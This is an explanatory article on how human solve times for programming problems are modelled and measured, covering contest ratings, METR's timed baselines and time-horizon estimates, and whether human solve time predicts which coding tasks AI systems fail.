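Average solve times can be very misleading when people attempt different problems. Van der Linden and colleagues studied a version of the armed forces test that chose questions to match each person's ability. They found that abler people spent more time on the test because they received harder questions, even though ability and speed were almost uncorrelated. Similarly, in contests, the strongest contestants are the ones who reach the harder late problems, so comparing average time per problem would make them look slow.

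A joint model can also help when few people have attempted a problem. Difficulty and time intensity are correlated, so people's times contain some information about difficulty, and van der Linden reports that adding them substantially improved estimates from small samples. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes one free package for fitting such models, which also allows a person's speed to change during a test.

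Contest data do not fit these models directly. In an exam, a wrong answer ends the attempt, and the time spent on it is still recorded. Contestants can keep working after a wrong answer, and those who never succeed have no solve time. The LNIRT software can treat missing answers as missing at random or as a planned part of the test's design. Neither is right for a contestant who ran out of time, because the solve times missing at the end of a round are mostly long. A version for contests would need to estimate the chance of ever solving a problem separately from the time a successful solver needs.

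### Predicting solve time from ability

Jarušek and Pelánek model problems that people work on until they solve them, so they leave out failure entirely. Each student has a single ability θ, and the model predicts the logarithm of the solve time as

*b* + *a*θ

where *b* is the log time for a student of average ability and *a* is the slope. The slope averages −1, so more able students finish sooner. A steeper slope means higher discrimination. The model also estimates a randomness value for each problem, which is how widely the times of equally able students vary. One might expect the token puzzle to have high randomness and the car park low randomness, since progress on the car park is steady.

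They tested the model on data from a tutoring website with more than 5,000 users, who had solved over 220,000 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. For each type of problem, they fitted the model to 90% of the data and predicted the rest. On Robotanist, where students program a robot, predicting the average time for every student gave a typical error of 1.31 in log time. Adjusting for each student's usual speed reduced the error to 1.21, and the full model reduced it to 1.19. The full model was slightly worse than the simple adjustment on two of the nine types of problem. If the logarithms are natural ones, an error of 1.19 is a factor of about 3.3, so predictions for one student and one problem are very rough.

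The model is more useful for ordering problems. Average times make harder problems look quicker than they are, as with the two Python exercises, because mostly stronger students reach them. The full model accounts for the ability of each problem's solvers. Its ordering was better than the average-time ordering at showing which of two problems an individual student solved faster.

AtCoder Problems uses almost the same equation for contest problems. For each problem, it fits a straight line to contestants' ratings and solve times, then uses the line to predict how long a user with a given rating would take. In the site's source code, the line predicts the logarithm of the time. The main difference from the tutoring model is that AtCoder Problems uses a contestant's existing rating instead of an ability estimated from solve times. Two contestants with the same rating therefore get the same prediction,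 even if one always works faster and makes more mistakes. The line also describes only people who solved the problem, so missing long times affect it as they do any other estimate from contest data.

AtCoder Problems recommends practice problems and shows the user's chance of solving each one and the predicted median solve time in separate columns. The user can ask for problems with an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of success. A contestant with half an hour can then look for a problem that is hard enough to be worth trying and short enough to finish.

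### Diffusion models

The models so far describe only how long people take. A diffusion model also describes how they arrive at an answer. In this model, the solver gathers evidence, and the total rises and falls partly at random until it reaches one of two thresholds. The solver answers correctly if the total reaches the upper threshold and incorrectly if it reaches the lower one. The decision time is the time it takes to reach either.

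Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, connect such a process to item response theory. In their model, the evidence tends towards a level that depends on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. If the process ran for a long time without thresholds, the chance of finding the evidence above zero would equal the chance of success in item response theory. Each item also has its own evidence threshold, so two items can give a person the same chance of success while one takes longer because it requires more evidence before an answer.

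Unlike van der Linden's model, this one predicts that quick answers will be less accurate than slow ones when a person's ability is above an item's difficulty, and more accurate when it is below. Majumdar and Bhaktha tried the model on mathematics results from PISA 2018, an international school assessment. It estimated different time demands for items of similar difficulty, and it predicted answers held back from the fitting almost as accurately as the hierarchical model did. They also found places where it failed to account for accuracy and time.

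So far, the diffusion model is more useful for explanation than for improving predictions. In its present form, it also fits contests poorly, because a contestant whose program fails can return to the problem, and one who has no idea what to do never produces an answer. Models with a single threshold for a solution, where a solver gives up once progress becomes too slow, look more suitable.

### How a difficulty rating absorbs solve time

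A worked example shows how much of a difficulty rating can come from time. Suppose 60% of contestants rated 2000 would solve each of two problems if they had unlimited time. Among those who would succeed, the median solve time is 20 minutes for one problem and 80 minutes for the other. For each problem, the logarithms of the solve times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, which covers both differences in speed between contestants and chance. Everyone has 60 minutes left in the round when they start either problem.

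For the shorter problem, 60 minutes is three times the median. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, or 1.83 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution about 97% of the eventual solvers finish in time. That is 58% of all contestants (0.6 × 0.97). For the longer problem, 60 minutes is three quarters of the median, which is 0.48 standard deviations below it on the log scale. Only 32% of the eventual solvers finish in time, or 19% of all contestants.

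Putting these shares into the Elo formula gives difficulty ratings of about 1944 and 2252. With no time limit, both problems would be rated about 1930. The time limit therefore adds only 14 points to the shorter problem but 322 to the longer one. The result depends heavily on how much time is left:

| Minutes left | Finish the 20-minute problem | Its rating | Finish the 80-minute problem | Its rating |
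|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 2035 | 3% | 2600 |
| 60 | 58% | 1944 | 19% | 2252 |
| 120 | 60% | 1930 | 45% | 2035 |
| No limit | 60% | 1930 | 60% | 1930 |

The same 80-minute problem would be rated about 220 points higher if contestants reached it with one hour left instead of two. This is slightly more than most of the corrections that Codeforces users suggested for hard problems in Div. 3 rounds, which strong contestants also tend to reach late. The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't prove that time pressure caused the difference between divisions, but they show that its effect could be large enough to do so.

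Censoring also distorts the recorded solve times. The longer problem has a true median of 80 minutes, but with 60 minutes left, the contestants who finish it have a median of about 44, because everyone who needed more than an hour is missing. The recorded median for the shorter problem is still close to 20 minutes. In the successful submissions alone, the longer problem therefore appears to take about twice as long as the shorter one, when it actually takes four times as long.

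### One score or two numbers

A contest rating is already a kind of combined score for difficulty and solve time, in which the length of the round and the position of the problem determine how much solve time counts. This works well enough for predicting who will solve a problem in a similar contest, but less well when the conditions change.

Two problems can have the same rating but different solve times. Suppose contestants rated 2000 again have an hour left. All of them could eventually solve the first problem, in a median time of 80 minutes. Only 33% could ever solve the second, but those who could would take a median of 20 minutes. About 32% would finish each problem within the hour, so both are rated about 2130. With two hours, 75% would finish the first and 33% the second, so the ratings would fall to about 1810 and 2120.

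The single rating does not predict this. A contestant who fails the first problem needs to write code faster or start earlier, while one who fails the second needs to learn to find the idea. An AI system that can write a long program in a minute would have a big advantage over people on the first problem, but its speed would help little on the second.

One could instead convert time to difficulty at a fixed rate. In Hilton's model, the odds of success halve with each doubling of a task's length, so each doubling is worth about 120 Elo points, and a task four times as long would be rated about 240 points higher. He compared this with METR's data by fitting a curve for each solver, where a slope of 1 would match his model exactly. The slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and the slope for people was 0.56. A doubling in length is therefore worth between 85 and 136 points for the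 AI models but about 67 for people. The rate depends on who is solving the tasks, and it would probably be different again for contest puzzles, where longer problems need not be harder.

Reporting two numbers avoids having to choose an exchange rate, but it doesn't put problems in a single order. If the token puzzle is more difficult and the car park takes longer, a teacher who wants to arrange them from easiest to hardest still has to decide which matters more. That decision can depend on the purpose. An employer might give more weight to time, while a coach preparing students for a long contest might give more weight to the share who would ever find the solution. Anyone with both numbers can combine them either way, but nobody can recover them from a combined score.

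## How are human solve times measured, and how far can they be trusted?

Contest sites can rate a problem's difficulty from a list of who solved it, but estimating its time intensity also requires knowing how long the solvers worked. Researchers have timed paid participants, reconstructed times from contest logs, and predicted times without observing anyone work.

### Timed experiments

METR has timed people to compare them with AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Each attempt's record is a *human baseline*, which shows how a person did on the same task as the AI system under roughly the same rules.

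Many of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The 97 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used range from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another by studying examples, then write a script that does the conversion.

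The contractors who attempt these tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same written instructions as the AI agents and work in the same computing environment. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays one bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other people on the same task. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They excluded failures, attempts at tasks they did not use, and attempts that broke the rules.

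Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of METR's data and put the typical number of attempts per task at about four. METR combines the times of successful attempts using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. For times of 20, 40 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean is about 50 minutes and the ordinary mean is about 73, because the slowest time has less influence on the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the times for a task are roughly log-normal and because it predicts AI systems' results better.

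According to METR (2026), using ordinary means would make the task lengths about 25% longer on average. If times are log-normal, a gap of that size implies a standard deviation of about 0.67 in log time. The true spread may be somewhat larger, because the gap between the two means tends to be smaller when each task has only a few recorded times. The value of 0.6 in the earlier examples is therefore realistic, if slightly low.

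Some of the lengths are not measured solve times. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR sets the length of these tasks at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the later version of the data, which has 228 tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid times or too few successes. Long tasks are the most affected, as METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

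Kwa and colleagues' check of six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, gives some idea of how far such estimates can be off. Annotators had sorted the tasks by how long they thought an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR's contractors attempted four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" category and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks labelled one to four hours each took between two and three hours. The sample is very small, and the contractors' lack of those first few hours with the code probably explains part of the gap on the short tasks.

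Measured times can mislead when a task is short. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Two tasks could therefore have similar measured times even if one requires much more work. For tasks of a few seconds, METR timed its own employees with a special web application, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds.

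### Failed attempts

METR's average solve times leave out everyone who failed. This makes tasks look shorter than they are if the people who fail are mostly those who would have taken longest, which is a form of survivor bias.

Suppose five people attempt a task that would take them 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 hours, and everyone has to stop after four hours. The first three finish, and the task's recorded length is the geometric mean of their times, 1.8 hours. Without the limit, the geometric mean for all five would have been 3.4 hours, nearly twice as long. Counting the two missing times as four hours each raises the mean to 2.5 hours, which is still too low because both people needed more than four hours.

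Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use an attempt that stopped unfinished at four hours as evidence that the solve time is longer than that, without assigning an exact value. It works best when the reason for stopping is unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed. This is true of a fixed time limit, but less so when people give up because they can see they are far from a solution.

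METR's failed attempts also include those by people who lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The payment scheme encouraged some people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If someone leaves after 20 minutes because another task pays better, that time tells us very little about how long the first task takes. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successes: such failures have no counterpart in an AI system, and estimating how the chance of success grows with time would be expensive because it would take many more attempts for each task.

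They accept that these lengths are probably too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeed. When they applied the method they use for AI systems to their contractors, it gave a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, but it still indicates that many attempts at long tasks ended without a solve time. A length based on successes should therefore be reported with the number of people who tried, how many succeeded and how long the others worked before stopping.

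### How many people to time

Even if everyone succeeds, a handful of people may happen to be unusually fast or slow. With a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time, the average log time of *n* people has a standard error of 0.6/√*n*, or 0.3 for four people. About 95% of four-person estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is 0.59 on the log scale, or a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

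For a task whose true typical time is 60 minutes, the estimates would fall in these ranges:

| Successful solvers | Factor either way | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 19 to 194 minutes |
| 2 | 2.3 | 26 to 138 minutes |
| 4 | 1.8 | 33 to 108 minutes |
| 16 | 1.3 | 45 to 81 minutes |

If four people solve each task, one that typically takes 45 minutes could easily be measured as longer than one that typically takes 60. METR usually has four people attempt a task, but often fewer than four succeed, so many of its task lengths are less certain than the third row indicates.

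The table also assumes that the spread is known. If the spread has to be estimated from the same four times, the factor is about 2.6 instead of 1.8. The log-normal curve may also understate the uncertainty. In a forum comment on METR's data, Korenblit, a data science student, reported that times for the same task include more extreme values than a log-normal distribution would produce, and that a distribution with heavier tails fitted better.

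These errors matter less for conclusions about a whole set of tasks, because some tasks will seem too long and others too short, and with 228 tasks many of the errors cancel. They still add uncertainty that an analysis can easily miss. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, warns that its margins of uncertainty are too narrow because it treats the human times as known. Survivor bias does not cancel, because it makes nearly every affected task look shorter.

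Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, and timing more people is expensive, particularly for long tasks. *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance*, a blog post on RE-Bench, points out that most of the benchmark's 61 experts had time for only one eight-hour task, which leaves around ten people for each of the seven tasks.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Who the solvers are can matter more than how many there are. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long they took the repository's maintainers and outside contractors. They had both times for four issues:

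| Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score, where 1 means ready to merge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The issue in the last row required only simple comments in ten Python files. Contractors often had to learn the repository's tools and methods before starting, which the maintainers already knew. The third contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue, and four issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio. But even the smallest ratio is far larger than the sampling error for four solvers.

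Van der Linden's model can't correct for this by giving maintainers a higher speed, because it assumes a person has the same speed on every task, and maintainers are fast only in projects they know. A published solve time should therefore be reported with what the solvers knew beforehand. METR's choice of newcomers is reasonable for comparing people with an AI agent that is also new to the project. A company deciding whether to give a bug to the agent or to the person who wrote the code should use the maintainer's time.

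METR says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because its solvers are newcomers. Survivor bias makes the lengths shorter, as does the contractors' skill, which Kwa and colleagues think is well above the average software engineer's. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

Context matters less in programming contests, but a contestant who solved a similar puzzle about odd and even counts last month may still finish the token puzzle in three minutes.

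### Whether people may use AI

METR barred AI tools for the HCAST tasks but allowed them for RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the RE-Bench human scores. Both rules can be defended, but barring AI lets researchers compare times from different years, because the times measure what people can do by themselves. If solvers may use AI, their times will fall as the tools improve, and a task that takes four hours one year may take one hour the next, even if the task and the person are the same.

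Many programmers now use AI, so times measured without it no longer describe how they work. An employer estimating what a task will cost needs the time with the tools its staff use. Programmers who are used to AI help may also be slower without it than they once were, in which case even the times without AI would not be stable. Times without AI are still more useful for comparing an AI system with people, because otherwise the human times would partly reflect AI help. Researchers then have to enforce the ban on AI, which is much easier with METR's recordings than in an online contest.

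### Contest logs

Contests provide far more solve times than any experiment, at no extra cost. But contest logs record when someone submitted a correct program, not when they started working on the problem.

Suppose a contestant solves the first problem of a round after 8 minutes, the second after 25 and the token puzzle after 70. The puzzle took less than 70 minutes, because the contestant also solved two other problems in that time. Subtracting the time of the previous success gives 45 minutes, but this is correct only if the contestant spent all of those 45 minutes on the puzzle and hadn't worked on it earlier. They may have spent 30 of them on the car park problem before abandoning it, so the puzzle took only 15. Or they may have read the puzzle at the start and thought about it on and off, so it took more than 45.

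Rejected submissions can help a little in estimating when a contestant worked on a problem. A wrong answer to the car park problem at minute 50 shows that the contestant was working on it around then, but someone who gives up before submitting anything leaves no record. The times are most reliable for the problem a contestant tries first, because they start it when the round starts. In a team contest, three people can work on different problems at once, so the gap between two successes may have little to do with the time either problem took.

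Another option is to use only the fastest solvers, who are less likely to have spent long on a wrong approach or another problem. The resulting estimate is much too short for a typical contestant, and the error grows with the number of solvers. Suppose a problem has a median solve time of 20 minutes and the usual spread of 0.6. If ten people solve it, the mean of the five fastest times will be about 13 minutes. With 100 solvers it will be about 6 minutes, and with 1,000 it will be less than 4.

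Easy problems usually have more solvers, so the average of the fastest times tends to be lower for an easy problem even if most people take just as long as on a harder one. This average therefore mixes solve time with difficulty, which a separate measure of time is supposed to avoid. It is also vulnerable to cheating, because a few contestants who submit a language model's solution within two minutes could make up most of the five fastest times, though they would hardly change the median of 1,000.

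The median solve time among all solvers avoids these two problems but is still too short when many people run out of time, as with the 80-minute problem in the earlier example. A good estimate from contest logs would need to include everyone who worked on the problem, even those who ran out of time, but the logs do not reliably identify them.

### Predictions by a language model

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human work people were handing over to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody had timed a person on these requests, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a language model, how many minutes of active work an experienced human would need without AI, excluding time spent waiting for approvals or for software to build. By these estimates, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take a human more than eight hours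 grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues applied the same method to 1,000 random Codeforces problems. The estimated times correlated at 0.65 with the mean of the five fastest solve times and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings. They conclude that the model can distinguish simple problems from complicated ones.

The check provides much weaker evidence that the estimated number of minutes is right. If every estimate were twice as long, the correlations would be the same. The estimates were generally longer than the fastest times, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the speed of the contestants in the comparison. This is plausible, since the five fastest of 1,000 solvers in the example above needed less than a fifth of the median time. But with a gap that large, the estimates could also be two or three times too long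 for an ordinary programmer without the comparison revealing it.

The check also doesn't show that the model estimates time rather than difficulty, because its estimates follow the difficulty ratings at least as closely as they follow the fastest times. Johnston and colleagues don't describe correcting for time that contestants spent on earlier problems. If the times run from the start of the round, harder problems will tend to have longer times simply because people reach them later. Codeforces problems and their ratings are public, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of them in training.

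A better test would use problems with similar difficulty ratings but very different solve times. If the model estimated an hour for the car park problem and 15 minutes for an equally difficult puzzle, and people took about that long, it would be estimating more than difficulty. Success on contest problems would still not show that the model can estimate how long requests to Codex would take a person, because many of them involve a codebase where the time depends on what the person already knows.

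### Predictions from AI systems' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) predicts human solve times without using the text of the task. It fits an item response model to a table of which AI models succeeded on which tasks, with the AI models in place of human test-takers. The table draws on several benchmarks and has results for a little over half of the model-task pairs.

This produces difficulties on a scale with no natural unit. To convert them to minutes, Liu and colleagues plot METR's human times against the difficulties of METR's tasks and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so on the fitted line, a task two units harder than a 10-minute task takes about 51 minutes. They can then use the line to estimate a human time for any task that enough AI models have attempted, even if no person has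 been timed on it.

The line accounts for 81% of the variance in log time among METR's tasks, but Liu and colleagues fitted it to those same tasks. The tasks also take anywhere from a second to many hours, so even a rough relationship would account for much of the variance. Cybench is a fairer test. It is a set of cybersecurity challenges from past competitions, whose organisers recorded how long the first successful solve took. On these, BRIDGE accounted for 45% of the variance, and 92.3% of its predictions were between half and double the recorded time.

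Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler approaches. One replaced the item response model with the share of AI models that solved each task, which doesn't account for the abilities of the models that attempted it. Its predictions for Cybench were much too short. The other asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the time from a description. Their estimates put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but were too long. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were too close together to separate the longest tasks from the rest. BRIDGE agreed with the annotators' time categories there better than either approach did.

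BRIDGE is therefore the best of the methods in this comparison, but the Cybench result has important limits. Liu and colleagues left out every task that no AI model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable, so the test provides little evidence about the hardest tasks. The recorded times are also for the first solve of each task, which is usually much faster than a typical solve. BRIDGE's estimates are scaled to METR's task lengths, which are averages over people new to a task, so it isn't clear why they should match first-solve times in minutes. The agreement may be partly a coincidence.

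Missing results are less of a concern. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the recorded results and refitted the model, the difficulty ranking of the tasks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97). This shows that the difficulty estimates are stable, but not that they correspond to human time.

BRIDGE's main weakness for contest problems is that it predicts the same human time for any two tasks that are equally difficult for AI models. If the models fail the token puzzle more often than the car park problem, it will predict that the puzzle takes people longer, although the car park problem needs several hundred lines of code. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems, so a method like BRIDGE has little basis for distinguishing solve times in that range, where many contest problems fall.

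BRIDGE's predicted times also can't be used to test whether AI systems tend to fail the tasks that take people longest, which requires times measured from people. BRIDGE predicts longer human times for tasks that more AI models fail, so its predictions would be related to AI failures even if people's actual solve times were not.

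## Does human solve time predict which coding tasks AI systems fail?

Across METR's software tasks as a whole, AI systems tend to fail the ones that take people longest. METR's task lengths come from people's times and experts' estimates, not from AI systems' results, so this pattern isn't true by definition. Human time predicts failure much less well among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and hardly at all for some other kinds of work.

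### The curve behind the time horizon

METR gives an AI agent several tries at each task and records each one as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. For a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve gives the chance of success *p*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Doubling *t* adds one to log₂(*t*), so the log-odds fall by *b* each time the human time doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

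Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 0.6, roughly the average slope that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for its original set of tasks. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, halvings of an hour, which is about 12 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of five. Each doubling in task length is equivalent to the system losing about 104 Elo points, which is within the range of 85 to 136 from Hilton's fits for AI models.

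The 60 minutes is how long people need, not how long the AI system runs. An agent that finishes an hour-long task in five minutes has the same horizon as one that takes all night, if they succeed equally often. METR also warns against taking the figure to mean how long an agent can work by itself.

When a system has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its results are consistent on some of those tasks and vary between runs on others. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and had the chance of success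 that the curve gives.

Human solve time is therefore a much better predictor of how many tasks of a given length a system will fail than of which ones it will fail. The same system may reliably solve one task that takes people two hours and reliably fail another.

### METR's estimates

METR's current horizons rest on a set of 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original study. The estimates for a selection of systems have grown from minutes to many hours:

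| AI system | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

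The first five rows are from METR's release of the larger task set. METR later corrected a fitting error, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set has few very long tasks and METR has often had to estimate how long people would need for them.

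The problem was worse for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. When a system solves nearly every task, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for the same systems. When METR moved to the larger set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For systems released since 2024, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

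METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, and she gave about a one in five chance to anything above 40 hours. The new tasks ease the shortage of long tasks, but their human solve times are estimates, and an error in them would carry over into the horizon.

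### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. In their first model, they replaced log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve *f*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

The curve is a spline, which joins several smooth pieces end to end. Nguyen and Fithian required it never to fall, so longer tasks can't become easier, but otherwise fitted its shape to the data. All 26 systems share the same *f* and *b*, and only *a*, the system's ability, differs between them. Each part of the shared curve is therefore fitted to far more data than it would be if each system had its own curve.

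Their second model is closer to item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than the spline predicts from human time. Related tasks share part of this difference, since a system that can solve one variant of a task can often solve the others. The model also allows repeated runs to agree more often than independent runs would, so eight identical results on one task don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

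In both models, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. With a slope of 0.6, METR's equation predicts that a system that solves half of 4-minute tasks will solve 24% of 15-minute tasks, but the actual drop is much smaller because both times fall on the flat part of the curve.

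To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and the families into five groups. They kept each family in one group so that a model couldn't predict a task from a near copy of it. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for every group. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, which gave 12 measures. One score was the average squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened.

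Both new models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. That line gave all systems the same slope and had already done better than METR's usual version, which has separate slopes, on 11 of the 12. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the splines gave almost the same curve. The flat stretch therefore affects estimates of past AI progress more than the latest estimates.

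The results don't show why the curve is flat there. One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task reading the instructions and working out how to submit, as they did in the short attempts that Kwa and colleagues watched. If two tasks differ mainly in how long the instructions take to read, one may take a person twice as long without being any harder for a language model. The curve could also be flat because the longer tasks are of different kinds from the shorter ones.

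Many contest problems also take between 2 and 30 minutes. If we know only how long problems take humans, METR's data give little reason to expect a language model to fail a 25-minute problem much more often than a 5-minute one. But METR's tasks aren't contest puzzles, and a set of contest problems with measured solve times could show a different relationship between solve time and failure rate.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their second model. Abilities have no natural unit, so the researchers chose the zero and scale that best fitted METR's figures. The two sets of numbers then matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's figures were closer to these rescaled abilities than to the second model's own time horizons.

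This happens because the estimate of a system's ability uses its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only part of the range. A straight line can therefore rank the systems well and space them sensibly even if it gives the wrong human time for some of them. METR's numbers are good evidence about which systems are more able, but a figure such as "10 minutes" is a less reliable measure of the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

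### Contest problems, videos and other work

The question for other kinds of work is whether *b* is still large enough for human time to be useful. METR examined this for several existing benchmarks. It considered the relationship too weak for a time horizon if *b* was below 0.25 for more than half of the AI systems, which means that doubling the length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. The measures of length varied a great deal in quality:

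| Tasks | Measure of length | How well length predicted AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original software tasks | Mostly measured human times | Strongly |
| LiveCodeBench contest problems | 8, 20 or 40 minutes, depending on the difficulty label | Very strongly |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | Times noted by experts | Well for a weaker system, poorly for a stronger one |
| Video-MME, questions about videos | Length of the video | Weakly |
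| SWE-Lancer, freelance software jobs | Price range of the job | No significant relation for OpenAI's o1 |

The LiveCodeBench result, which appears at first to be the best evidence that human time predicts failure on contest problems, uses estimated solve times because nobody timed people on these problems. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the comparison, assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems because LeetCode problems took him roughly that long when he was preparing for interviews. The result therefore shows that AI systems fail problems labelled hard more often than those labelled easy, but it can't show whether they fail long problems more often than equally difficult short ones.

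The slope suggests that length is not the whole explanation. METR calculated that if each doubling of human time mattered as much on LiveCodeBench as on its own tasks, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones. If an easy problem takes eight minutes, a hard one would take more than five hours, which is clearly too long. METR suspects that the hard problems are also harder in other ways. We should expect this if the hard group contains many problems like the token puzzle, where the difficulty is finding an idea rather than the amount of work.

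To settle the question, researchers would again need contest problems with similar difficulty ratings but different measured solve times. AI systems might even do better on the problems that take people longer, because they write routine code quickly.

The video results show that a time horizon based on length can mislead when length doesn't reflect the work involved. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Calling this a 1,000-minute time horizon would make no sense. A viewer can skip through a long film to answer one question, so the video's length is not a good estimate of the time a person needs.

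METR then asked whether the problem was only that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, another benchmark, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. METR's explanation is that a question about a longer clip usually doesn't require more steps. The car park problem is different because every extra rule is another thing to get right.

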